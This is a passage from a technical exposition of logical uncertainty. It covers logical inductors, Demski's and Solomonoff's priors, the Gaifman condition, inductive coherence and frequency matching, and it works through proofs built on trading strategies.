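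Positive weights for theories don't guarantee good predictions either. *A problem with the modified Demski prior* considers a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time, with one sentence for each toss. Programs that predict every toss steadily lose weight as a group, because some of them are wrong each time. Even if they predict heads in the right proportion, only about 2^−881 of their weight is left after 1,000 tosses. A program that makes no predictions about the first 1,000 tosses loses no weight over them, and specifying the number 1,000 takes only about 20 bits, which multiplies its initial weight by about 2^−20. By toss 1,001, the programs that start predicting there far outweigh those that predicted every earlier toss, although none of their predictions have been tested. The argument is a sketch, since programs that predict only some of the tosses might still make the prior predict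 well, but its author thinks this very unlikely.

### The traders that enforce the floor

Logical inductors satisfy uniform non-dogmatism. To see why, suppose that φ_1, φ_2, ... are consistent together with Γ, but their limiting prices come arbitrarily close to 0. For each whole number k, Garrabrant and colleagues define a trader that buys shares in sentences on the list only when they cost less than 1/(k+1) dollars, and stops when it has k+1 shares, so it never spends more than $1. There is always an open world in which all the sentences it has bought are true. In that world its k+1 shares are worth k+1 dollars, so it is at least k dollars ahead.

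Each of these traders has only a limited gain, so the proof combines them. The combined trader places 1/2^j of the orders of the trader with k = j × 2^j, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

| j | k | Buys below | Fraction of orders | Largest loss | Gain if every φ_n is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | $0.50 | at least $1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1/9 | 1/4 | $0.25 | at least $2 |
| 3 | 24 | 1/25 | 1/8 | $0.125 | at least $3 |
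| 10 | 10,240 | 1/10,241 | 1/1,024 | under $0.001 | at least $10 |

The combined trader's losses add up to at most $1, but its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor's market can't be exploited this way, so the prices must have a positive lower bound.

The combined trader also has to be fast, although the program that lists the axioms may be slow. The trader uses a trivially true sentence while it waits for the program, and returns to every φ_n infinitely often so that it doesn't miss a later fall in price. The proof is by contradiction, so it shows that ε exists without giving its value.

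### Floors that depend on complexity

Garrabrant and colleagues can say more about how the floors for single sentences compare. Take a universal machine, one that can run any program, and feed it a string of bits. The prefix complexity κ(φ) is the length of the shortest string that makes it print φ. There is a constant C > 0 such that

P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^−κ(φ)

for every sentence φ that Γ does not refute, and P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^−κ(φ) for every φ that Γ does not prove. A consistent sentence with a complexity of 20 bits has a probability of at least C times about one in a million. At 40 bits, the floor is C times about one in a trillion.

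The proof uses another family of traders. The kth trader buys up to k+1 shares of each sentence φ, but only at prices below 2^−κ(φ)/(k+1), so it spends at most 2^−κ(φ) dollars on φ. If we feed the machine coin tosses, it prints φ with probability at least 2^−κ(φ), so these amounts add up to at most $1 over all sentences. No program can calculate κ(φ), because a shorter string may always turn up, so the trader uses the shortest string found so far, which can only lower its price limit. If no constant C worked, then for every k the kth trader would eventually own k+1 shares of some sentence that Γ does not refute, and combining these traders as above would exploit the market.

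The theorem does not give the value of C. If C is 1/2, the 20-bit sentence has a floor of about one in two million, but if C is 2^−100, the floor is about 10^−36. The bound therefore gives no usable number for a particular sentence such as Con(PA). It only limits how quickly the floors can fall as sentences become more complex.

The bound is even less informative about particular sentences because complexity depends on the choice of universal machine. If each of two machines can simulate the other using a 50-bit translation program, a sentence's complexity differs by at most 50 bits between them, and dividing C by 2^50 compensates for the difference. The theorem therefore holds for both machines, although the simpler of two sentences on one machine may be the more complex on the other. The theorem also doesn't imply that simpler sentences are more probable, since "φ or ψ" is at least as probable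 as φ but usually takes longer to specify.

The complexity bound also can't replace uniform non-dogmatism, because its floor for the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC falls to 0 as n grows, whereas uniform non-dogmatism gives one positive floor for all n. A program can print this conjunction using a fixed part that lists the axioms and at most about 2 log₂ n bits to specify n. For 1,000 axioms, this gives a floor of some constant times one in a million, far above the 2^−1,000 that independent even odds would give.

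### Comparison with the universal semimeasure

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction uses random programs in a similar way. It feeds fair coin tosses to a universal machine that prints bits one at a time and can't erase them. The universal semimeasure M(σ) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string σ. For example, if a 50-bit program prints 1s forever, M gives a run of 1s of any length a probability of at least 2^−50. A fair coin would give a run of 1,000 a probability of 2^−1,000.

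M is called a semimeasure because M(σ) can be greater than M(σ0) + M(σ1), since the machine may print σ and then nothing more. *Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) compares this to water leaking at the junctions of a branching network. No program can compute M exactly, but one can approximate it from below by running the machine on more inputs for longer. M is universal, meaning that for any other semimeasure ν that a program can approximate from below, there is a constant c > 0 such that M(σ) ≥ c·ν(σ) for every string σ.

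To use a logical inductor for the same task, add symbols b_1, b_2, ... that Γ says nothing about, and let b_n mean "the nth bit is 1". The string 01101 then corresponds to the sentence "not b_1, and b_2, and b_3, and not b_4, and b_5". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's limit dominates M, which means that there is a constant C > 0 with

P_∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ) for every finite string σ.

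Demski explains that a distribution that dominates another needs at most a fixed amount of extra evidence to reach the same conclusions, however long the series. If C is one in a million, the extra evidence is about 20 bits, or 20 observations that each double the odds of the right hypothesis. M dominates the probabilities for the 30 per cent coin, so with probability 1 a logical inductor's limit learns to predict that coin.

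Each trader in this proof has $1. The kth trader buys a string σ only when its price is below M(σ)/(2(k+1)), using the best lower estimate of M(σ) so far, so each cent it spends buys an average payout, weighted by M, of at least 2(k+1) cents. Once it has spent 50 cents, the average payout is at least k+1 dollars. The total weight of M is at most 1, so some sequence of bits pays at least the average, and that sequence is consistent with Γ. The trader can therefore gain at least k dollars while risking $1. If P_∞ did not dominate M, there would be such a trader for every k, and a combination of them would exploit the market.

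M does not dominate P_∞ in return, because M gives the set of completions of PA probability 0, while P_∞ gives it positive probability. We can write a completion of PA as an infinite string whose nth bit records whether the nth sentence is true. A program can list conditions on b_1, b_2, ... that together mean "these bits form a completion of PA", such as "b_n is true" whenever the nth sentence is a theorem of PA. These conditions are consistent with Γ, so P_∞ gives them a positive joint probability by uniform non-dogmatism.

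To see why, suppose that M gave them a total weight of 0.10. This is how a program could then separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences:

1. For some length, the opening strings of completions have a total weight of at most 0.12. Write this finite set of strings into the program.
2. Given a sentence φ, approximate M from below on longer strings that begin with one of these and include the bit for φ. Stop when their total weight reaches 0.08.
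3. Answer "yes" if at least half of that weight is on strings that make φ true, and "no" otherwise.

The chosen answer has weight at least 0.04. If φ were a theorem and the answer were "no", that weight would be on strings outside every completion, leaving at most 0.08 for the completions, which are supposed to have 0.10. The answer is therefore "yes" for every theorem and, by the same argument, "no" for every refutable sentence, but no program can separate theorems from refutable sentences in this way. The argument doesn't apply to P_∞, because no program can approximate P_∞ from below.

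Bienvenu and Porter call a set of infinite strings negligible if no program with access to coin tosses produces one of its members with positive probability. *Dimensionality and randomness* (2024) notes that they also give an equivalent definition in terms of M. Completions of PA are negligible in a particularly strong sense, because the chance of producing even the first n bits of one falls to 0 at a computable rate as n grows. Demski's random process escapes this result only because its approximation can withdraw sentences after finding a contradiction, whereas Solomonoff's machine can't withdraw bits it has printed.

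### Conditioning on the axioms a few at a time

The difference matters to a designer who wants to start with pure logic and add axioms later. Let ψ_n be the conjunction of the first n axioms of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if (P_1, P_2, ...) is a logical inductor for pure logic, then the conditional probabilities

P_1(φ | ψ_1), P_2(φ | ψ_2), P_3(φ | ψ_3), ...

form a logical inductor for PA. The designer can add one axiom a day, or several, and the resulting sequence converges to a limit that is coherent with respect to PA and uniformly non-dogmatic.

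The proof turns any trader that exploits the conditional market into one that exploits the original market. Suppose that on some day ψ_n costs 2 cents and "φ and ψ_n" costs 1.5 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 75 cents. When the first trader buys a share of φ at that price, the second buys a share of "φ and ψ_n" and sells three quarters of a share of ψ_n. Both trades are worth 1.5 cents, so the second trader pays nothing overall.

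| World | Worth of the share bought | Owed on the shares sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ_n false | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| ψ_n and φ true | $1 | $0.75 | +$0.25 |
| ψ_n true, φ false | $0 | $0.75 | −$0.75 |

If the axioms are true, the result is the same as buying φ for 75 cents, and if they are false, no money is gained or lost. Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional probabilities at 1 because early prices may imply higher values. For example, if "φ and ψ_n" costs 12 cents and ψ_n costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12.

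As with a single sentence, dividing by the price of the condition is safe because that price stays above a fixed positive number from some day on. For the growing conjunctions ψ_n, uniform non-dogmatism guarantees this lower bound. Without it, small pricing errors would have a growing effect on the conditional probability. If ψ_n cost one millionth of a dollar, an error of a ten-millionth of a dollar in the price of "φ and ψ_n" would change the conditional probability by 0.1.

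One could try the same with M by numbering the sentences and treating their truth values as a string of bits, but Demski describes two difficulties. First, M doesn't account for logic, so after conditioning on A it still gives some probability to "not A", which has a different bit. Second, the programs behind M must print their bits from first to last, but the theorems of PA don't turn up in a convenient order. He sketches alternatives in which programs can fill in the bits in any order, but these don't account for logic either.

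One could address the first difficulty by also conditioning on the rules of logic, for example that A and "not A" have opposite bits. But as the conditions accumulate, they leave only completions of PA, to which M gives probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the joint probability of the conditions must go to 0, so the conditional probabilities may have problems, such as never converging.

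## The conflict with certainty about universal laws

Suppose a program has returned 0, 1 or 2 on each of its first million inputs, and nobody can prove that it always will. Most people would be fairly sure that it always will, and would expect to become surer as more outputs fit the pattern. A natural requirement is that a reasoner's belief in such a universal law approach certainty as confirming instances accumulate. For arithmetic, this requirement conflicts with others from the previous sections.

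### Learning a law from its instances

The Gaifman condition puts the demand in terms of probabilities:

P(for every x, φ(x)) = the limit of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(n)) as n grows.

In any coherent assignment, the left side is at most the right side, because the law implies each finite conjunction. The condition requires the two sides to be equal. If the left side is smaller, the reasoner gives positive probability to the law being false without any of 0, 1, 2, ... being a counterexample.

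Hutter and colleagues prove that closing the gap is exactly what learning requires. Since the law implies its instances, its conditional probability after the first n+1 of them is

P(for every x, φ(x)) / P(φ(0) and ... and φ(n)).

This ratio approaches 1 if the law has positive probability and the denominator converges to that probability. If the denominator converges to a higher value, the ratio converges to a value below 1. If the law's probability starts at 0, it stays at 0.

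Two reasoners consider an endless series of ravens, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first gives probability 0.01 to "all ravens are black" and the remaining 0.99 to the hypothesis that each raven's colour is decided by a fair coin toss. The second does the same, except that it moves 0.03 from the coin hypothesis to the possibility that ravens 0, 1, 2, ... are all black but some raven is not.

| Black ravens seen | "All are black", no gap | "All are black", gap of 0.03 |
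|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.25 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.25 |

The second reasoner never gives the law a probability above one in four, because no observation can count against the exceptions she has in mind. Her opinion is odd but consistent. Hutter and colleagues describe an interpretation that adds extra numbers to the ordinary ones, in which a predicate B holds of everything except one extra number. No name in the language refers to that exception, so "B(0)", "B(1)" and so on are all true, although "for every x, B(x)" is false.

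Someone who is certain that each raven's color is an independent fair coin flip does even worse. She gives the next raven an even chance of being black however many black ones she has seen, and she is always certain that a non-black raven exists. Hutter and colleagues conclude that a prior must give weight to sentences with quantifiers, even if it is only used to predict the next raven.

The condition is easy to defend when the names cover everything there is, because Mercier and colleagues prove that it then follows from coherence. If every interpretation contains only the individuals 0, 1, 2, ..., the law fails exactly where one of its instances fails, and the weights of these cases add up as they should. They also give reasons for thinking about laws in this way. An empiricist may hold that nothing should remain uncertain once every observation is in. Someone with more practical aims may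 say that a reasoner needs laws only about the things she will meet, which form a countable series. Hutter and colleagues think a reasoning system should at minimum become convinced of a regularity that never fails, and that most systems have trouble doing this.

The case looks stronger still in arithmetic, since 0, 1, 2, ... are all the numbers there are.

### Two readings of non-dogmatism

PA proves each instance of a true Π1 law "for every x, φ(x)" by calculation, whereas the color of each raven has to be observed. Every finite conjunction of the law's instances therefore has probability 1 in a coherent limit, and the Gaifman condition gives the law probability 1 too.

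C1, the sentence that PA is consistent, is a true Π1 sentence, so the Gaifman condition requires it to have probability 1. But PA does not prove C1, so non-dogmatism requires its probability to be below 1. The two requirements therefore contradict each other, whether or not the probabilities are computable.

Hutter and colleagues escape by weakening non-dogmatism. They start from a principle of Antoine Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century mathematician, that an event of probability 0 picked out in advance will not happen. It follows that whatever can happen needs a positive probability, and they distinguish two versions of this:

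- Under the strong version, a sentence needs a positive probability if it is true in any interpretation at all. When the axioms of Γ are taken for granted, this is the non-dogmatism of the previous sections.
- Under the plain version, a sentence needs a positive probability only if it is true in a "separating" interpretation, which is roughly one where every false law has a counterexample that the language can name.

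A language whose only name is a shows the difference. The sentence "a has the property, but something lacks it" is consistent, but only something without a name can lack the property. The strong version gives this sentence a positive probability. The Gaifman condition gives it probability 0, because with only one name, "everything has the property" must be as probable as "a has the property".

The plain version is compatible with the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues show this with a mixture like the earlier one, which gave each consistent sentence its own completion, except that theirs uses only separating interpretations. They also prove that an assignment can confirm every law that holds in a separating interpretation exactly when it meets both the Gaifman condition and the plain version.

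The result depends on what the language can name. Hutter and colleagues exclude an operator meaning "the x such that ..." from their logic because it would let the language name the extra number at which B fails. The instances of a law would then include claims about extra numbers, so checking 0, 1, 2, ... would no longer be enough to confirm the law.

A sentence of pure arithmetic is true in a separating interpretation exactly when it is true of the ordinary numbers. The plain version therefore guarantees nonzero probability only to true arithmetic sentences, and a reasoner may end up certain that "not C1" is false. Someone who wants the probabilities to record what PA leaves open needs the strong version, but the plain one is a reasonable choice for degrees of belief about the actual numbers.

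The plain version leads to no immediate contradiction. An assignment that gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false one 0 is coherent, satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives every true sentence a probability above 0. The conflict returns when a program has to compute values that converge to the probabilities.

### A program that waits to be doubted

Suppose that a computable belief sequence converges, with limit 1 on every true Π1 sentence. Suppose also that if PA proves two sentences are not both true, their limits add up to at most 1, which is only a small part of coherence.

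The probability of every false Π2 sentence must then converge to 0. If "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)" is false, it fails for some number k, so "for every y, not R(k, y)" is a true Π1 sentence and its probability converges to 1. The two sentences are mutually exclusive, so their limiting probabilities sum to at most 1, and the false sentence's limit must be 0.

The probabilities of true Π2 sentences can't all stay above 0, although this would be desirable. Let τ be the sentence "program p stops on every input". On input k, p computes the reasoner's probability for τ on day k, day k+1 and so on, and stops at the first day on which that probability is below 1/(k+1). Gödel's self-reference techniques allow p to contain a description of itself, so it can identify τ.

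Suppose p ran forever on some input, say 9. Then "p never stops on input 9" would be a true Π1 sentence, so its probability would converge to 1 and the probability of τ would converge to 0. But p runs forever on input 9 only if the probability of τ is at least 1/10 on every day from day 9 on, which contradicts a limit of 0. The same argument works for every other input, so p always stops and τ is true. On input 9, p finds a day when the probability of τ is below 1/10, on input 999 a day when it is below 1/1,000, and so on. Since the probability of τ converges, its limit must be 0.

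The reasoner can prove that p stops on any given input by running p on that input. She is certain of every instance of the law that p stops on all inputs, but she gives the law itself probability 0.

The same argument has a standard form in logic. The limit of a sentence's probability is above 0 exactly when there are a positive margin and a day such that the probability exceeds the margin on every later day. If the limit were above 0 for all true Π2 sentences and 0 for all false ones, truth for Π2 sentences would be definable by a Σ2 statement, which has the form "there is an x such that for every y". No such definition exists, because a Π2 sentence could use it to assert its own falsehood.

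Will Sawin and Demski proved a theorem of this kind at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. According to MIRI's summary of their report, they assume "some plausible coherence properties" and that belief in a true Π1 statement converges to 1 as the agent sees more examples. They conclude that some short true Π2 statements have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities. The argument with p leads to a limit of exactly 0 for a single sentence, which is also short if the reasoner's program is short, because p needs little beyond the text of that program.

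### Why full coherence makes it worse

No program can approach a fully coherent limit that is certain of every true Π1 sentence, even if the limit is wrong about a few Π2 sentences, a compromise the theorem seems to allow. A second self-referring sentence, ρ, shows why.

Call ρ "low from day N" if its probability is below 2/3 on every day from N on, and "high from day N" if its probability is above 1/3 on all those days. Both are Π1 statements. Since the probability of ρ converges, at least one of them must be true for some N. Let ρ be the sentence "ρ is low from some day N and is not high from day N or any earlier day."

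- If this is true, let N be the first day from which ρ is low. "ρ is low from day N" is a true Π1 sentence, so it ends at 1. PA can check that ρ is not high from day N or earlier, because on some later day its probability is 1/3 or less. Together these facts imply ρ, so ρ must end at 1. But its probability stays below 2/3.
- If it is false, ρ becomes permanently high first, or on the same day. Let that day be M. "ρ is high from day M" is then a true Π1 sentence, and together with facts that PA can check it refutes ρ. So ρ must end at 0, but its probability stays above 1/3.

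Both cases are impossible. A computable belief sequence with a coherent limit over PA must therefore assign some true Π1 sentence a limiting probability below 1, even if we allow it to be wrong about any number of Π2 sentences. A computable sequence that becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence must either violate part of coherence or have some probabilities that never converge.

### Certainty about every law is truth itself

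The Gaifman condition applies to all laws, not only to Π1 sentences. Mercier and colleagues prove that just one coherent assignment over PA satisfies it in full. Their theorem prints the addition condition with a product where it needs a sum. (With a product, giving every sentence probability 1 would satisfy all the conditions.) The proof goes through the sentences of arithmetic in order of their quantifiers:

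1. Take "there is a y such that R(y)", where a program can check R. If it is true, PA proves it from an example, so it has probability 1. If it is false, PA refutes "R(0) or ... or R(n)" for every n. All these disjunctions have probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does the sentence.
2. A Π1 sentence is the negation of a sentence of this kind, so it has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
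3. Each instance of a Π2 sentence is of the kind in step 1, so its probability already matches its truth value. If all the instances are true, every finite conjunction of them has probability 1, and the Gaifman condition gives the whole sentence 1. If one instance is false, the sentence can't be more probable than that instance, so it has probability 0.
4. The same reasoning works for each further quantifier. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with finitely many quantifiers at the front, so the argument reaches all of them.

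Every sentence therefore has probability 1 if it is true of the ordinary numbers and 0 if it is false, which leaves no uncertainty. C1, C2 and all the later consistency sentences have probability 1, and the twin prime conjecture has probability either 0 or 1.

By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines this assignment of probabilities, so no computable sequence of beliefs converges to it. Even a machine that could look up which programs halt could not produce beliefs that converge to it, because a formula of arithmetic can describe what such a machine does.

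| Gaifman condition required for | Coherent limits over PA that remain | Can a program approach one? |
|---|---|---|
| No sentences | All weighted mixtures of completions | Yes |
| Π1 sentences | Those with true Π1 sentences at 1 and false Π2 sentences at 0 | No, but a formula of arithmetic can define one |
| All sentences | Only truth in the ordinary numbers | No, and no formula of arithmetic defines it |

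Applying Lindenbaum's construction to PA with every true Π1 sentence added as an axiom gives an example for the middle row. A formula can describe this construction, but no program can even list the axioms.

### A program that never stops

Logical inductors are in the top row, so they never become certain of some true laws. The practical effect is easiest to see with a program q that goes through all proofs from the axioms of PA and stops if it finds one that ends in 0=1. PA is consistent, so q never stops, but "q never stops" is equivalent to C1, which PA does not prove.

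Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors are non-dogmatic, which keeps the limit for "q stops" above 0. In the running example, the limit for C1 is 0.9, so the limit for "q stops" is 0.1. Running q for a trillion steps or more doesn't bring this limit closer to 0.

But Garrabrant and colleagues show that the reasoner does learn not to expect q to stop within any time limit that a program can calculate from the day number, however fast the limit grows.

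| Sentence priced on day n | Price as n grows |
|---|---|
| q stops within n steps | tends to 0 |
| q stops within 2^n steps | tends to 0 |
| q stops within 10^(10^n) steps | tends to 0 |
| q stops | tends to 0.1 |

The third row is far beyond what the reasoner could check by running q. On day 20, the time limit already has 10^20 digits.

A simple trader enforces these prices. Suppose the price of "q stops within 10^(10^n) steps" were above 5 cents on infinitely many days. On one such day the trader sells a share and waits until the deductive process refutes that sentence. This may take an extremely long time, but it eventually happens because the sentence is false and a finite calculation settles it. The trader then owes nothing on the share, keeps at least 5 cents, and sells another the next time the price is high enough. It never has more than one unsettled share, so it never risks as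 much as a dollar, while its gains grow without limit. With gradual thresholds, its orders also vary continuously with the price. No logical inductor can therefore have such prices, and the same argument works for any margin in place of 5 cents.

This trader can't do the same with "q stops" at 10 cents, because after the first sale it waits for a refutation in PA, and none exists.

The 0.1 is the probability assigned to the completions of PA in which C1 is false. These completions agree with all the others about what q does within any ordinary number of steps, so running q for longer can't distinguish them from the others.

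This also answers the complaint that such a reasoner refuses to learn from a trillion successes. A black raven is evidence for the law that all ravens are black because it might have been another colour, and it counts against the hypothesis that the colours are random. By contrast, the statement that q is still running after a trillion steps is a theorem of PA, so it holds in every completion, including those in which q eventually stops. It reduces the reasoner's uncertainty when she learns it, but in the limit she has already taken it fully into account.

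### Choosing what to give up

A reasoner who gives up computability can satisfy all the other requirements, provided non-dogmatism is read plainly. This option is most attractive for a theory of how an ideal reasoner learns about the world. In a language with empirical symbols as well as arithmetic, the Gaifman condition fixes only the probabilities of arithmetical sentences, so distributions can still differ about ravens and coins. Gaifman and Snir prove that a distribution satisfying the condition is determined by its values on quantifier-free combinations of empirical statements, such as "toss 5 lands heads and toss 7 does not". They therefore count a distribution as definable if a formula of arithmetic defines these values. Mercier and colleagues object that definable distributions would then cover almost nothing that uses arithmetic, although arithmetic was added to the language to express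 richer hypotheses.

The objection is less damaging for someone studying what tosses show about a coin's bias, since she never meant to be uncertain about arithmetic, but it is decisive for a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics. Hutter and colleagues regard finding reasonable approximations as the main remaining task, but no program's guesses can even converge to the right values for the arithmetical part of their theory.

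A process can instead keep certainty about Π1 sentences and accept probability 0 for some true Π2 sentences. As ρ shows, it must then also give up full coherence for its probabilities to converge. A simple process of this kind gives probability 1 to every published theorem and every Π1 sentence that nobody has refuted yet, and 0 to everything else. Each probability changes at most twice, all true Π1 sentences end at 1, and all false ones end at 0. Every sentence that ends at 1 is true, so two mutually exclusive sentences never both end at 1.

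This could suit someone who only asks about laws that a single calculation could refute, such as Goldbach's conjecture or "this program never outputs 3", because she would be right about all of them in the limit. But the process would leave both the twin prime conjecture and its negation at 0 unless somebody proved one of them. A probability of 0 would then mean only that nobody has a proof, as with the process that waits at 0 for proofs. The process is also certain of every false Π1 sentence, however implausible, until someone finds a counterexample.

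A designer who wants usable probabilities loses the least by giving up certainty about laws. She keeps a computable process, a coherent limit and non-dogmatism in the strong sense, and the example of q suggests that the loss has little effect on predictions. It matters mainly when she must act on whether something will ever happen, with no time limit. For example, a bet that costs $1 if q ever stops has an expected cost of 10 cents by her limiting probabilities, although the bettor will never have to pay.

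She can still add C1 to her axioms, or any list of laws that a program can print, as long as they are consistent with the rest of her theory. But no program can list exactly the true Π1 sentences, so whichever laws she adds, the probabilities of some true Π1 sentences will converge to limits below 1.

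## Checking beliefs before the limit

Suppose a program prg takes and returns a whole number, and nobody has run it on input 7 yet. A reasoner assigns 100% probability to both "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1", although the program can't return both, and keeps these probabilities until the run ends. Garrabrant and colleagues use this example to show that coherence in the limit is not enough.

A designer could produce such a reasoner by taking a belief sequence that passes every test on limits and holding every sentence of the form "prg(n) = k" at probability 1 until the deductive process has settled the value of prg(n). If prg halts on every input, each of these sentences stays at 1 without a proof for only finitely many days, so no limit changes. The altered sequence still converges, and its limit is still coherent and uniformly non-dogmatic. But on every day it assigns probability 1 to infinitely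 many contradictory claims about prg, and it is right only about inputs whose values the deductive process has already settled.

Probabilities for computations are useful mainly before the computations finish. MIRI gives the example of choosing between quicksort and mergesort to sort a particular set of data. Running both would show which is faster, but by then the data would be sorted and the choice would no longer matter.

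### Coherence among the worlds still open

I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950, and Hacking proposed another in 1967. Pettigrew's standard, which builds on Hacking's and is described in the section on betting, requires only that the reasoner avoid bets that together lose money in every world she has not yet ruled out.

Pettigrew's example is a student who starts a truth table for Peirce's law, (((p→q)→p)→p). If only logically possible worlds counted, she would be irrational to doubt the law at all before finishing the fourth row.

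An argument that he credits to the philosopher James Joyce applies this to accuracy instead of bets. Measure the error of a probability by its squared distance from 1 if the sentence is true and from 0 if it is false. For the two claims about prg(7), the total errors are:

| World | 100% and 100% | 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only "prg(7) = 0" is true | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only "prg(7) = 1" is true | 1 | 0.5 |
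| Neither is true | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both are true | 0 | 0.5 |

Until the reasoner notices that the claims exclude each other, the last row is still a possible world for her, and she can't be sure that 50% and 50% would be more accurate. Once she notices, she can rule that row out. 50% and 50% is more accurate in every remaining world, so she has to change her mind.

Pettigrew treats learning a logical fact and learning an empirical one alike, since both rule out worlds. To decide when ignorance of logic deserves criticism, he uses Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a later choice worse on average. An ideal agent loses nothing by thinking, so she has no excuse for missing a logical truth. Hacking's bettor has a good excuse, because she would have to spend more on computing a digit than she could win.

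This standard is reasonable for judging people, but it lets a reasoner repeat the same mistake about every new computation until she has run it, as the section on betting showed with digits of π. A process meant to anticipate results must also learn from patterns, such as prg returning 0, 1 or 2 on each of its first million inputs.

### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Inductive Coherence*, require a reasoner to pick up such patterns before she can prove each case. They consider lists φ_1, φ_2, ... for which a program can write out the nth sentence in a number of steps polynomial in n. Writing down "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" takes hardly any time, for example, even if prg(n) itself takes centuries. They then look at the probability of the nth sentence on day n. An approximation scheme is inductively coherent over Γ if it meets three conditions:

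- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If Γ proves that each sentence on such a list implies the next, P_n(φ_n) converges.
- If Γ proves, for every n, that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true, then P_n(φ_n) + P_n(ψ_n) + P_n(χ_n) tends to 1.

For lists that repeat one sentence forever, these conditions imply coherence in the limit, as the section on coherence showed. They imply much more for lists that change. If every φ_n is a theorem, P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If each φ_n is provably equivalent to ψ_n, then exactly one sentence is true in the pair φ_n and "not φ_n", and likewise in the pair ψ_n and "not φ_n". Adding a contradiction to each pair and comparing the sums of the probabilities shows that the difference between P_n(φ_n) and P_n(ψ_n) tends to 0.

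The second condition deals with infinite lists of claims of which at most one can be true, such as "the first input on which prg returns 3 is n". Let D_n say that one of the first n claims is true. Each D_n implies the next, so the probability of D_n on day n converges, and the probability of D_(n−1) on that day has the same limit. Exactly one of D_(n−1), the nth claim and "not D_n" is true, so the nth claim's probability must account for the difference between the probabilities of D_(n−1) and D_n, and therefore tends to 0.

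*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proposed an early version of this definition in 2015, called "uniform coherence", and illustrated it with the sentences "PA is consistent on proofs of length up to n". The probability of the nth sentence on day n must tend to 1 as n grows, although the probability of C1 can stay below 1, as with the program q in the previous section.

*Inductive Coherence* proves that the version of Demski's prior that draws whole programs meets all three conditions. Suppose a program prints a list of theorems. The day-n approximation draws 2^n random strings, which for large n almost certainly include that program. By then it has almost certainly discarded any earlier list that conflicts with the program's output, so it accepts the whole output, including theorems whose proofs are far too long for it to find.

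But Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason why an inductively coherent reasoner should give a probability of 10% to "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7". The three conditions concern what Γ proves about every sentence in a list, and this sentence belongs to a list in which only some sentences are true.

### Matching frequencies

A good reasoner who knows nothing else about a claim should assign it a probability equal to the frequency with which similar claims are true. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this requirement to Savage in 1967. The requirement is hard to make precise because it depends on which claims count as similar.

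Demski's original prior fails even when the reasoner is told both the class of claims and how often claims in it are true. Paul Christiano noticed the problem, and Hahn works through it in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*. Suppose the reasoner is told that exactly 90% of 10^100 logically unrelated sentences φ(1), φ(2), ... are true, so exactly 10^99 are false.

For each i, the prior is as likely to draw "not φ(i)" as φ(i), so about half the sentences it reaches come out false. After about 2 × 10^99 sentences, it has reached the maximum of 10^99 false ones, so the remaining 8 × 10^99 must all be true.

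If the prior reached the sentences in an evenly mixed order, each would have a 20% chance of being among those decided by a coin and an 80% chance of being among the rest. Its probability would be

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9,

which is correct. But the prior favours short sentences. It almost certainly reaches φ(1) early and so gives it about 0.5. The same is true of φ(c) when c is a hundred-digit number that a short formula describes. Among the 1,000 simplest sentences, the prior expects about 500 to be false, where an even sample would contain about 100, and it gives almost no chance to a figure below 200. Hahn concludes that the prior is extremely confident that short statements are exceptions to general trends, even when nothing else distinguishes them.

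The most promising repair he reports is to instead tell the reasoner that a sentence drawn with the prior's own weights is true with probability 90%, but the language has no way to refer to those weights.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a harder task, in which the reasoner has to find the frequency herself. Benford's law says that in many collections of numbers the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30.1% of the numbers begin with 1. The powers of 3 provably follow this law. The test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that begins with 27 and 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The next number is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. Assuming that the numbers in this sequence also follow Benford's law, a method passes if the probability it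 gives to "the nth number begins with 1" tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

A program could pass by having the answer written into it, so the general version of the test covers every list that looks random to fast programs. When a fast program selects sentences from such a list, the fraction that are true may differ from the overall frequency p only by about as much as it would for real coin tosses. For m selected sentences, the permitted difference shrinks in proportion to √(log log m / m). It is larger for longer selecting programs because there are more of them to try.

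The algorithm that passes this test searches for the right reference class, the set of similar claims to compare a sentence with. It treats each short program that accepts the sentence as defining a possible class and calculates the fraction of the class's settled members that are true. It then checks whether another short program can pick out a subset with a clearly different fraction. For example, if half of the even-numbered claims in a class are true and none of the odd-numbered ones are, the overall frequency of 25% is wrong for both groups, so the class is a poor choice.

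This method isn't designed to reach a coherent limit or to make related estimates agree. If it compares "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" with three different classes, it might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* raised the question in 2015 of whether one predictor could be inductively coherent and also match frequencies. In early 2016, MIRI could achieve these two properties separately but not together.

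### Both demands from one criterion

Logical inductors, which Garrabrant and colleagues presented later that year, meet both. The results concern lists that a program can write out in polynomial time, and again compare the nth sentence with the probabilities on day n:

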